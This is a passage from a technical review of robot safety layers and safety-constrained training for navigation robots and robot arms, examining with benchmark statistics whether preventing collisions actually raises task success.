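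### Whether collisions cause the failures

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence for how safety constraints could raise task success. In FLaRe's episodes, cumulative cost and success have a correlation of −0.39, so episodes with more violations tend to fail. The p-value is about 0.00000002, so the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance. They write that unsafe behaviors "often contribute to or coincide with failure". For SafeVLA the correlation is −0.18, and they conclude that its safety is largely independent of whether it succeeds.

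The data don't fully support the second conclusion. The p-value for SafeVLA is 0.014, and Zhang and colleagues call the correlation insignificant because they chose a threshold of 1%. At the more common 5%, it would be significant. The correlations and p-values are consistent with samples of about 189 episodes per policy, roughly the number in the test for one task. With samples of that size, the difference between −0.39 and −0.18 is probably real. But SafeVLA's costs also vary much less because it has no episodes with very high costs, and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same.

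The breakdown of costs by type points to a specific way in which violations might cause failures.

| Violation | FLaRe, cost per episode | SafeVLA, cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Total | 12.010 | 1.770 |

Corner violations make up 65% of FLaRe's cost, and SafeVLA reduces them by 93%. By definition, they involve getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight space, which uses up steps that the robot needs. On the project page, Zhang and colleagues show a baseline robot that has to find and pick up a rolling pin. It gets trapped in a narrow hallway and keeps hitting the furniture, while a door frame that has left its view blocks the way out. A robot that had learned to stay out of such places could complete tasks that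 this one fails. (Contact with dangerous equipment was slightly more common with SafeVLA than with FLaRe, but it was rare for both.)

FLaRe fails about 36 of the 200 object-finding tasks and SafeVLA about 27. If getting stuck caused only a quarter of FLaRe's failures, preventing it would account for the whole reported gain.

The correlation doesn't show that unsafe behavior causes failure, because failing can also raise an episode's cost. Suppose a robot bumps into something once every 50 steps, and no bump affects the outcome. An episode that the robot completes in 150 steps has a cost of 3. An episode in which it never finds the object runs to the 600-step limit and has a cost of 12. Failed episodes then have four times the cost of successful ones, even though collisions cause none of the failures.

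One of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments shows something like this. They put the robots in scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, where success was close to zero for every policy. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.68, almost six times its usual level. The robot was going to fail these tasks whether it hit anything or not, so the failure came first and the collisions followed. Rewording the instructions with synonyms had a similar effect, cutting FLaRe's success to 57.0% and raising its cost to 41.48.

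SafeVLA's cost in the impossible scenes was only 2.20. Zhang and colleagues observe that the robot tends to explore cautiously for a while, then largely stops moving if it finds no way forward. A robot that stops moving adds little extra cost when it fails, so its cost and success would be only weakly correlated even if collisions had never caused a failure in either policy. The weaker correlation is therefore not evidence that SafeVLA removed a cause of failure.

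Zhang and colleagues relate success only to the cumulative cost of the whole episode, which is affected by the episode's length. Using cost per step, or cost in the first 50 steps, would reduce that effect. Neither measure would account for clutter in the house, which can cause both more collisions and more failures.

Changing the robot's collisions directly is a better test, and the run-time method from Nguyen and colleagues comes close to that. It intervenes mainly when the robot is about to repeat an action that has just failed or led to a collision, and substitutes another action that is also likely under the policy. In one object-finding episode, the robot without the method keeps trying to drive forward where it can't, and fails with a cost of 23. With the method, it turns and backs away, and it reaches the apple it was looking for at a cost of 11.

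Nguyen and colleagues chose that episode as an illustration, but the full test showed no gain in task success. The two policies together completed 799 of 1,064 tasks without the method and 797 with it. The method lowered cost in all six combinations of task and policy, by 1.9% to 57.5%. The largest relative reduction was in object finding with the task-optimized policy, where cost fell from 7.97 to 3.39 and the number of completed tasks fell from 156 to 151. A less selective method, which weighs the risk of every action at every step, cut costs by 36% to 88% but reduced the total number of completed tasks to 674. Its episodes were shorter, and in the apple example the robot stopped early without completing the task, at a cost of 3.

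These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, that fewer collisions automatically mean more completed tasks, but they don't rule out a benefit from constrained training. The run-time method usually acts after the robot has hit something, when it may be deep in a corner. Training can teach the robot to choose a different way through the room long before a collision.

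## Navigation robots that collisions stop

The simplest way for a safety constraint to raise task success is to prevent collisions that would have made the task fail. Pham and colleagues tested this with VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for robots that follow written directions through a building. They ran the same trained policies with and without a run-time safety layer, under both options of a simulator setting that determines whether obstacles stop the robot. The layer prevented most collisions under both options, but success rose by 7 to 29 percentage points when obstacles stopped the robot and stayed about the same when they didn't.

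### Sliding and blocking

The tests use Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes. Habitat does not compute the forces between a robot and a wall. It relies on a navigation mesh, a map of the floor positions where a cylinder the size of the robot fits. If a forward step would end outside the mesh, the result depends on the setting:

- Sliding: the simulator moves the robot to a nearby position on the mesh, so it glides along the obstacle. A robot that is touching a wall and tries to drive 25 cm into it at a 45-degree angle ends up about 18 cm further along the wall.
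- Blocking: the simulator rejects the step, and the robot stays at or near its starting position. It can still turn.

In both settings, a collision is a forward step that the mesh cuts short.

Researchers have known for years that sliding distorts results. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) reported that trained policies used sliding to "cheat" by taking routes that seemed to pass through walls. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warned that such policies fail badly on real robots, whose bump sensors stop them on contact, and disabled sliding in its object-finding benchmark. Sliding is still the usual setting for robots that follow written directions. Of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed that report standard results for this task, only three state whether they allowed sliding.

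Pham and colleagues ran six published policies on the main test, R2R-CE, which has 1,839 episodes in scanned buildings absent from the policies' training data. Seq2Seq and CMA are recurrent networks from 2020, StreamVLN and OmniNav are VLA models, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 plan their routes on a graph of places. With sliding off, the six policies' success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav dropped from first place, at 67.5%, to third, at 31.4%.

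Since the policies and episodes were the same, the loss shows that collisions cause many failures when they stop the robot. In the two-route example, this would mean a higher q, the chance that a collision causes failure. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the same switch in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*. They caution that contact also changes what the robot sees next and how long the episode lasts, so the drop does not measure the effect of any single collision.

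The episode records support the same conclusion. With sliding, 38.5 to 56.8% of successful episodes include at least one collision, depending on the policy. With blocking, 44 to 91% of these episodes fail, compared with 11 to 42% of the successful episodes that had no collisions. An episode without collisions should run identically in both settings, so the failures in the collision-free group probably come from randomness in the policies or the software. The higher failure rate among episodes with collisions is consistent with blocking causing the additional failures.

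### How the collision guard works

Pham and colleagues' safety layer, the collision guard, checks only forward steps, because turning cannot cause a collision in this simulator. It does not read the policy's internal scores.

1. Memory of blocked positions. After every forward step, the guard compares the robot's new position with the old one. If the robot moved less than 1 cm, the guard stores the old position and heading, and it later vetoes any forward step from the same place in nearly the same direction. The rule is almost never wrong: in recorded runs without the guard, all but one of the steps it flagged ended in a collision. But it cannot prevent the first collision at a given spot.
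2. Depth check. Before each forward step, the guard turns the current depth images into a set of 3D points. It then measures the gap between the robot's body and the nearest point at the place where the step would end, and vetoes the step if the gap is under 5 cm. This can prevent a first collision, but it misses edges of the mesh that have no visible surface. So that the check does not trap the robot, the guard starts letting flagged steps through after three depth vetoes in a row, and it ignores the check after 12 depth vetoes in one episode.
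3. Escape turn. After a veto, the guard considers headings at 15-degree intervals, up to 90 degrees to either side. It picks the smallest turn that leaves the next two steps clear, then drives one step, which has to pass the same checks. If no heading qualifies, it turns the robot toward the most open direction without driving.
4. Return of control. The policy chooses its next action from the new position.

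There is one exception. If the policy has already planned to stop, the guard carries out the stop instead of an escape.

### Success with and without the guard

Pham and colleagues tested the guard on five policies with blocking and on four of the same policies with sliding. The table shows task success on R2R-CE in percent.

| Policy | Sliding, no guard | Sliding, guard | Blocking, no guard | Blocking, guard |
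|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 63.8 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 56.3 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
| OmniNav | 67.5 | not tested | 31.4 | 60.7 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 56.7 | 27.7 | 50.1 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 29.6 | 12.1 | 24.7 |

With blocking, success rose by 6.9 to 29.3 points, and collisions fell by 62 to 98%. Chance cannot explain these gains. In the paired test of OmniNav, blocking turned 601 failures into successes and 62 successes into failures. On RxR-CE, a second test with longer routes and a different camera setup, the same guard raised success by 28.0 points for ETP-R1 and 26.3 for ETPNav.

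With sliding, the guard still removed 58 to 88% of collisions, and the safe success rate rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. But task success changed by only −0.8 to +0.7 points, and all four 95% intervals include zero. The runs had enough episodes to detect gains as large as those with blocking. Even if the two runs were independent samples, 1,839 episodes each would give a margin of error of about 3 points, less than half the smallest gain with blocking.

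The guard recovered 49 to 81% of the success each policy had lost to blocking. No policy with the guard did as well under blocking as it had under sliding without the guard. The guard therefore reversed part of the loss from blocking but did not make the policies better at finding their way.

### Safer or unstuck

Pham and colleagues call an episode stuck if the robot tries to move forward five times in a row without going anywhere. When collisions stop the robot and there is no guard, 43 to 71% of episodes are stuck. These episodes account for 93 to 100% of the guard's net gain in success for four of the policies and 79% for StreamVLN.

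Stuck robots often used up all the actions they were allowed. StreamVLN reached its limit of 500 actions in 52.9% of episodes without the guard and 1.1% with it. ETP-R1 is limited to 15 planning decisions per episode, and the share of episodes in which it used them all fell from 38.4% to 28.6% with the guard. OmniNav stops after 25 decisions without progress, so it fails without reaching the time limit.

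The guard forbids repeated blocked steps, so the number of stuck episodes would fall even if the robot still made no progress. Pham and colleagues therefore also counted episodes in which the robot moved less than half a meter over 40 actions. The share of these episodes also fell, from 13.2–67.8% without the guard to 10.1–22.5% with it.

To see which part of the guard does what, they removed parts of it and tested ETP-R1 with blocking:

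| Version of the guard | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 29.1 | 18.1 |
| Full guard | 57.4 | 39.2 | 3.2 |
| Memory of blocked positions only | 57.6 | 29.1 | 4.4 |
| Depth check only | 52.9 | 39.2 | 13.2 |
| Perfect collision predictor | 62.6 | 61.3 | 0.2 |

The memory alone produces the entire gain in task success but does not improve safe success. It acts only after the robot has hit something, so it gets the robot moving again without keeping it away from obstacles. Collisions per episode fall from 18.1 to 4.4 mainly because this count includes every repeated push against the same wall. If an unbroken series of pushes counts as one collision, collisions rise from 2.60 to 3.51 per episode, while task success rises by 7 percentage points.

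In this experiment, the depth check made the robot safer by preventing first contacts. It accounts for the entire gain in safe success but adds only 2.4 points of task success, since a robot that hits an obstacle the cameras missed can still push against it for the rest of the episode. The larger gain in task success came from ending repeated contacts.

With a perfect predictor, which reads the navigation mesh directly, the policy reaches 62.6%, 5 points more than with the memory alone. Preventing first contacts may therefore help somewhat when the predictions are accurate. But part of the gain may come from better escape turns, because the predictor also improves these and depth images often give the wrong turn. Even with perfect prediction, the policy stays 2 points below the 64.6% it reached with sliding and no guard.

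More caution can also lower task success. When Pham and colleagues based the depth check on the last eight images instead of only the current one, collisions fell to 2.1 per episode and safe success rose to 44.1%, but task success dropped from 57.4% to 55.2%. They attribute the drop to false vetoes.

These results may explain why Nguyen and colleagues' run-time method did not change the success rate of SafeVLA's policies, even though it also interrupts repeated failed actions. Interrupting those actions can raise success only if the robot would otherwise have stayed stuck for too long. For the same reason, SafeVLA's reduction in corner collisions would raise success only to the extent that those collisions trap the robot.

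### How much depends on the setup

Pham and colleagues developed the guard in the blocking setting, which may favor it there. However, they fixed its thresholds before the test, and a depth threshold of 10 cm would have given ETP-R1 a higher success rate (59.1%) than the 5 cm they used (57.4%).

The guard's twelve depth cameras may have contributed to the gain in success, though they are not an obvious explanation for it. The memory of blocked positions needs only a record of the robot's own movement. But the test of the memory alone removed only the depth veto, so the escape turn may still have used depth to choose a heading, as it normally does.

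The ETPNav baseline is weaker than the published system. *ETPNav* (2023) describes a routine called Tryout, which tries other headings when an obstacle blocks a step, to keep the robot from getting stuck. Pham and colleagues switched Tryout off in all their runs, so some of ETPNav's 10.7-point gain may only make up for its absence. This doesn't apply to StreamVLN, OmniNav or CMA, because Tryout works only with controllers that carry out multi-step plans. Two of those three policies had the largest gains.

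How much blocking lowers a policy's success also depends on how the policy was trained. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained robots to find the place shown in a photograph, either with sliding, where walls don't stop the robot, or with blocking, where they do. After training with sliding, one of their policies, DEBiT, succeeded in 90.5% of episodes with sliding but only 59.5% with blocking. After training with blocking, it reached 81.7% with blocking, so about 22 of the 31 points it lost came from training with sliding. The published results for Pham and colleagues' policies come from the sliding setting. If those policies also trained in it, the guard may partly make up for that training, and policies trained with blocking would gain less from the guard.

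A second policy in the same study, which had no such head start, did worse when trained with blocking. It reached 31.7% in a test with blocking, while a copy trained with sliding reached 54.6% in the same test. Monaci and colleagues suggest that the robot kept getting stuck during training, so it rarely saw its goal and learned little about the last part of the task. If so, a constraint that kept the robot away from walls during training might help it learn, but they did not test one.

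A navigation mesh is a crude model of contact, with no force, damage or moving objects. A real robot might push a chair aside and drive on, or fall over. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved existing policies into a simulator with realistic physics and legged and wheeled robots, where success fell by a relative 34%. Collisions and falls contributed to that drop, but so did changes such as camera height. Pham and colleagues have not tested their guard on a physical robot.

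### Evidence from physical robots

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reports that collisions in real buildings are hard to avoid, are often catastrophic and directly reduce task success. If physical robots behave more like simulated robots that stop when they hit an obstacle than like those that slide along it, avoiding collisions should raise their task success.

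*CARE* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this. Their safety layer estimates depth from the robot's ordinary camera image and turns the planned path away from nearby obstacles. They tested it with two navigation policies, NoMaD and ViNT, on three wheeled robots in a 24-meter corridor with boxes in the way. They ran ten trials of each combination and counted an arrival even if the robot had hit something.

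| Robot | NoMaD, arrivals without → with CARE (%) | ViNT, arrivals without → with CARE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot | 50 → 90 | 50 → 80 |
| TurtleBot4 | 20 → 50 | 70 → 100 |
| RoboMaster | 30 → 80 | 50 → 80 |

In total, the robots reached the goal in 27 of 60 trials without the layer and 48 of 60 with it. Ten trials per combination is a small sample, but the combined difference of 35 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance. When there were no boxes, the LoCoBot reached the goal in all ten trials with each policy, so the boxes caused its failures. The robots took up to 24% longer with the layer, which would matter under a tight time limit.

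Like the guard, CARE adds something the policies lack, in this case a separate network that estimates distances. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the failed robots were stuck. Their result supports the claim that avoiding obstacles raises success on real robots, but it does not separate the effect of preventing collisions from the effect of freeing the robot afterwards.

### Smaller gains and losses

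He and colleagues trained a policy to avoid collisions instead of adding a guard. Their method, VeSTA, builds on the existing policy DualVLN and keeps its high-level planner unchanged. During training, VeSTA tests short candidate paths in a simulator with blocking and penalizes those that collide or make no progress. A second network learns to pick the best candidate. On R2R-CE with blocking, the share of steps with a collision fell from 34.0% to 12.7%, but success rose only from 51.5% to 53.6%. If the test used all 1,839 episodes and the two runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about −1.2 to +5.3 points. He and colleagues treat the drop in collisions as their main evidence and the change in success as descriptive.

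This shows that a large drop in collisions doesn't always bring a large gain in success, even when collisions stop the robot. VeSTA's remaining collisions may include the long series of pushes that make tasks fail, or DualVLN may already have been better at freeing itself. The published averages aren't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Another training method, from *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Zhang, 2025), raised safe success rates by 2.1 to 8.5 points, with gains for every policy tested. In one example, the original policy gets stuck in front of a desk and the retrained one drives around it. But the results include only safe success, not task success.

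*Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a robot with wheels on its legs and reports lower task completion both when collisions rose and when they fell. Removing the robot's ability to detour around obstacles raised the share of attempts with obstacle contact by 7.4 percentage points and lowered completion by 11.1. Removing the routine that steers the robot back to its planned route lowered contact by 14.8 points but also lowered completion by 3.7. Each version had only 27 attempts, so 3.7 points is a single attempt.

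The clearest case of a safety layer lowering success comes from Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*. They compared several layers on identical simulated trials with a person walking through the scene. Any collision counts as a failure here, so success means safe success. The averages over three policies and three scenes are:

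| Safety layer | Safe success (%) | Trials without a collision (%) | Trials that ran out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 53.0 | 4.1 |
| Yoo and colleagues' own layer | 74.0 | 86.1 | 12.1 |
| NeRF-CBF | 37.0 | 66.4 | 29.4 |

NeRF-CBF, an earlier method, tests random variations of the policy's action against a 3D model of the scene and stops the robot if none of them looks safe. It prevented collisions, but it made more trials fail than it saved. The largest drop was in a lobby, where success fell from 65% to 22% and the share of trials that ran out of time rose from zero to 54%. Yoo and colleagues ran NeRF-CBF as a comparison for their own method, and it was designed for scenes without moving people, so it might have done better in a more suitable setting.

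*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated drones, which stayed safe but ran out of time when the controller behind the safety layer performed poorly. A layer that only vetoes actions depends on the controller to find another way forward. If the controller keeps outputting the same unsafe step, the vetoes can hold the robot in place as a wall would. Pham and colleagues' guard reduces this risk by turning the robot to a new heading and limiting the number of depth vetoes.

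## Safety layers for robot arms among obstacles

A robot arm that hits a milk carton may knock it over and carry on with its task, or it may push the carton onto the object it was about to pick up. Avoiding the carton raises task success only in the second case. Hu, Liu and colleagues first reported that AEGIS, their run-time safety layer, raised an arm's success rate on the SafeLIBERO benchmark by 17.25 percentage points, then gave the gain as 9.7 points in a later version of their paper. Another group measured a similar gain on the same benchmark, which puts obstacles where the arm is likely to hit them. On tasks without added obstacles, however, safety layers have mostly left success about the same, and in one case lowered it by 5 points.

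### How AEGIS changes an action

AEGIS runs alongside π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence. It first has to find the obstacle:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives a camera image and the robot's instruction. The prompt asks for the one object most likely to get in the robot's way and suggests a list of names.
2. An object detector, GroundingDINO, locates the named object in the image.
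3. Two depth cameras, one of them behind the scene, turn that part of the image into a set of 3D points.
4. AEGIS discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. It represents the gripper as a second ellipsoid.

The layer then checks each of the policy's actions, 20 times a second, using a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In AEGIS, h is roughly the gap between the two ellipsoids. The layer picks the command u that solves

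minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where u_policy is the motion that the policy asked for and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constraint limits how fast the gap may close, and the limit tightens as the gap shrinks. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, give the formal condition: h is a control barrier function if the robot always has some command that satisfies the constraint. A robot that starts safe and always obeys the constraint then stays safe.

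Take a gripper moving straight at an obstacle, with h as the gap in meters. In the first version of AEGIS, a command u moves the gripper at 0.2u meters per second, and α(h) = 10h. The gap therefore changes at a rate of −0.2u, and the constraint becomes

−0.2u ≥ −10h, or u ≤ 50h

If the policy keeps asking for u = 0.8, the layer responds like this:

| Gap | Highest allowed command | Command sent | Speed (cm/s) |
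|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 2.5 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |

When the gripper is 5 cm from the obstacle, the safety layer changes nothing. At 1 cm, the layer slows the gripper so that it moves only 0.5 cm before the next command, and the gap then halves at every step. The gripper therefore never touches the obstacle or gets past it. In three dimensions, the constraint limits only the component of motion toward the obstacle, so the gripper can still slide sideways or upward if the policy's command points partly that way.

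Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle as long as the two ellipsoids fully enclose the real gripper and obstacle. In their first tests, 22% of episodes still included a collision. They attribute these collisions to errors in finding and measuring the obstacle, and to other parts of the arm hitting it, which the layer does not model.

### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The arm rarely hits anything in it, so Hu and colleagues added obstacles such as milk cartons, wine bottles and moka pots. They took four tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites. Three of these suites test spatial relations, different objects and different goals, and the fourth, called Long, chains two subtasks together. Each task comes at two levels:

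- Level I: the obstacle stands close to the target object.
- Level II: the obstacle stands further away but in the arm's path.

That makes 32 scenarios. Each has 50 episodes with slightly different object positions, for a total of 1,600.

In SafeLIBERO, an episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves at all. The collision does not end the episode, and the robot still succeeds if it completes the task before the step limit. Fewer collisions therefore do not automatically raise the task success rate, which rises only when the arm completes more tasks.

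### Why the gain shrank between versions

| Version | Success, π0.5 alone (%) | Success with AEGIS (%) | Collision avoidance, π0.5 alone (%) | Collision avoidance with AEGIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.9 | 68.1 | 18.7 | 77.9 |
| Later | 57.8 | 67.5 | 17.1 | 68.9 |

Both gains are too large to be due to chance. With 1,600 episodes per policy, the 95% intervals are about 13.9 to 20.6 points for the first version and 6.4 to 13.0 points for the later one.

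The gain from adding AEGIS fell by about 7.5 points from the paper's first version to the later one, almost all because π0.5 alone improved by 6.9 points. The success rate with AEGIS barely changed. In the first version, Hu and colleagues let the gripper move but not rotate, for every model. They wanted to test only how well the layer avoids obstacles by shifting the gripper's position, and they predicted that allowing rotation might greatly raise success. The later version allows the full range of motion. The restriction had probably handicapped the unprotected policy and so inflated the layer's apparent benefit.

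The change matters most on the Long suite, where AEGIS raised success from 35.8% to 43.8% with the lock but lowered it from 54.3% to 46.3% without the lock. With 400 episodes per policy, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) also reports this drop and notes that both subtasks in a Long task require the layer to intervene.

### How a knocked obstacle spoils the task

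Hu and colleagues describe two ways in which collisions cause failures. A toppled obstacle can fall onto the target or block access to it, and the arm can get stuck on a heavy object such as a moka pot. They found the first problem most often in the Object suite at Level I, where the obstacle stands next to the item that the robot must pick up. Their first version's results for that suite support this explanation:

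| Object suite | Success without → with AEGIS (%) | Collision avoidance without → with AEGIS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level I, obstacle near the target | 36.5 → 84.0 | 12.5 → 58.5 |
| Level II, obstacle in the arm's path | 71.0 → 76.5 | 33.5 → 91.0 |

The layer prevented more collisions at Level II but added far fewer successes. The chance that a collision causes failure, q in the two-route example, is evidently high near the target and low along the path. When picking up orange juice at Level II, π0.5 alone hit the obstacle in 88% of episodes and still succeeded in 72%. AEGIS cut collisions to 6%, but success rose only to 74%.

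A few scenarios contribute much of the total gain. Two of the 32, both at Level I, account for 80 of the 276 extra successes. In these, π0.5 alone never picked up the milk and picked up the chocolate pudding in only 6% of episodes. With AEGIS, it picked up the milk in 74% of episodes and the pudding in 92%.

The pudding scenario also shows that a safety layer can help the arm succeed without preventing every collision. With AEGIS, the arm still moved the obstacle in 68% of episodes, so at least 60% of episodes included both a collision and a success. AEGIS may have made collisions lighter, but the benchmark counts light and hard collisions the same way.

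### How the gain depends on the number of collisions

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, ran their own test of π0.5 on SafeLIBERO. To compare with their method, they built an AEGIS-style barrier filter that takes the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start of each episode. Averaged over both levels, the filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 82.3% to 20.8% and raised success from 56.4% to 70.4%. This confirms that such a filter can raise task success on this benchmark. But in the Goal suite, success rose only at Level I, from 51.0% to 89.5%, and fell at Level II, from 66.0% to 55.0%.

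In both this test and the later version of AEGIS, the arm gained roughly one success for every four or five episodes in which the layer prevented a collision. At that ratio, preventing every collision in tasks where the policy collides in only 10% of episodes would raise success by about 2 percentage points. The ratio will differ between tasks, but the comparison shows how much the gain depends on where Hu and colleagues put the obstacles.

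*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied AEGIS's method to π0.5 on three other simulated tasks. In scenes without obstacles, the success rate was the same with and without the safety layer: 71.7% for picking up a cube, 74.5% for stacking cubes and 61.4% for stowing household objects.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a safety filter on existing benchmarks, including ordinary LIBERO. The filter checks actions with an exact simulator, so perception errors can't explain the results. It prevented many unsafe episodes, making all eight combinations of policy and benchmark safer by 11.5 to 30.8 points. The largest change in task success was a drop from 88.0% to 83.0% for π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks (95% interval −8.0 to −2.0 points), so no combination gained more than 5 points of success.

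Many safety violations on ordinary tasks evidently do not cause failure. *SafeVLA-Bench* compares policies on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. In one group of these tasks, the policies' success rates range from 43.1% to 81.9%, while their shares of safe episodes range only from 48.9% to 52.0%. If violations were a main cause of failure, the more successful policies should also be noticeably safer.

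### Fewer collisions without more successes

In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of layer on ordinary LIBERO tasks. SafeLoop moves the arm back to an earlier position when it predicts a hazard, rather than adjusting each action. A trained network uses the last three camera frames, the arm's joint positions and the policy's next action to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it would occur. About once a second, a much smaller network selects whether to continue, save the current position as a safe point or return to a saved one. After a return, the policy runs again and may take a different path because its actions are partly random.

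Lou and colleagues ran 24 tasks with 16 random seeds each, or 384 episodes per method. They counted body hazards (collisions, uncontrolled motion and getting stuck) and object hazards (such as dropping the target or knocking something over).

| Policy | Episodes with a body hazard, without → with SafeLoop (%) | Task success, without → with SafeLoop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 22.9 → 5.7 | 67.7 → 68.2 |
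| π0 | 20.8 → 5.2 | 59.4 → 59.6 |

With SafeLoop, 66 fewer OpenVLA-OFT episodes had a body hazard, but only two more succeeded. For π0, SafeLoop also cut the share of episodes with an object hazard from 30.2% to 6.8%, and one more episode succeeded. Lou and colleagues explain that their layer does not make the policy better at the task, so failures unrelated to hazards remain. The test is too small to rule out a gain of a few points, since the 95% interval for the change in OpenVLA-OFT's success rate runs from about −6 to +7 points. A gain as large as the 9.7 points on SafeLIBERO is unlikely.

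The navigation collision guard, by contrast, raised success by freeing stuck robots. SafeLoop also pulls the arm out of stuck positions, but on these tasks either few failures came from getting stuck or the policy often failed again after it resumed.

Moving obstacles give a similar picture even when collisions are common. Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves during the episode. Their own layer, KNOWS, tracks the obstacle and cut the share of episodes with a collision from 76.3% to 26.9%. Average success went from 69.4% to 69.1%. That average hides large changes in both directions:

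| Suite, moving obstacle | Success without a layer (%) | Success with KNOWS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.5 | 66.5 |
| Object | 48.5 | 78.5 |
| Goal | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| Long | 63.5 | 45.5 |

Task success rose 30 points on the Object suite and fell 20 points on the Spatial suite, so a test on only one suite would have suggested that safety constraints either raise or lower success, depending on the suite.

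Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, found much the same with a layer that protects the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. Over six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes, while success went from 62.9% to 61.4%. In the same tests, a version of AEGIS adapted from the original code lowered success from 65.4% to 53.7% when the obstacle slid 15 cm away. AEGIS does not update its first estimate of the obstacle's position, so it can keep the arm away from the obstacle's old position but let it hit the obstacle at its new one.

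### Arms that avoid the obstacle and fail anyway

Even a safety layer that works as intended can make a task harder. Hu and colleagues noticed that the arm sometimes avoids the obstacle but then fails to finish the task. The detour takes it to positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy behaves erratically. The layer keeps the gripper out of the obstacle but doesn't account for how to complete the task.

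Zou and colleagues measured how common such failures can be. They put fixed obstacles near the cube or along the arm's route and gave the barrier layer their exact positions. Their success rate counts only collision-free successes, so every episode is a safe success, a collision or a collision-free failure:

| Picking up a cube, fixed obstacles | Safe success (%) | Collision (%) | Collision-free failure (%) |
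|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 3.3 | 87.8 | 8.9 |
| π0.5 with the barrier layer | 16.2 | 23.0 | 60.8 |

The safety layer prevented most of the collisions, but the robot still failed its task in most of the episodes the layer made safe. Zou and colleagues inspected these failures and found that small corrections near the cube often disrupted the grasp, while avoiding large obstacles took the arm far from its usual path.

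They found that part of the low collision rate with moving obstacles came from early failures. A slight correction spoiled the grasp, and the episode failed before the arm had to avoid the obstacle. A robot can therefore have a low collision rate because it does very little. In one of their experiments, a policy trained without guidance from the VLA model collided in only 1.6% of episodes with moving obstacles but never picked up the cube.

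WBAG, the most protective layer tested on SafeLIBERO, also leaves many tasks unfinished. Zhen and colleagues designed it to protect the whole arm and any object the arm is holding. AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm or a carried bottle can still hit something. WBAG disturbed no other object in 97.4% of 1,600 episodes, which is a stricter test than monitoring a single obstacle. It completed the task safely in 59.4%. Even if it also completed the task in all of the 2.6% of episodes that were unsafe, its total success rate would be only 62.0%. That is lower than AEGIS's success rate in Hu and colleagues' tests, although the comparison is rough because the set-ups differed.

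### Correcting a planned path before the arm moves

If late corrections disrupt the task, earlier and smaller ones should do less harm. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, tested this idea. π0.5 produces ten actions at a time by a process called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a plan over ten steps. AEGIS corrects the actions only after this process has finished. English and colleagues correct the plan while the model is still refining it:

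1. After each refinement step, their method predicts where the gripper would be after each of the ten actions.
2. It computes the clearance B_j at each predicted position j and checks that B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_{j−1}, with γ = 0.9. Clearance may therefore shrink by at most 90% from one position to the next.
3. If any position fails the check, the method finds the smallest change to the ten actions that fixes the problem.
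4. The model continues refining from the corrected plan, so it can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour.

| SafeLIBERO | Task success (%) | Collision avoidance (%) | Success on Long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 50.9 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| AEGIS | 68.1 | 77.9 | 43.8 |
| Constrained flow matching | 81.6 | 82.8 | 76.8 |

The new method avoids only slightly more collisions than AEGIS, but its success rate is 13.5 points higher. This suggests that how a layer avoids an obstacle can matter as much as whether it does, especially on long tasks where the arm passes obstacles repeatedly.

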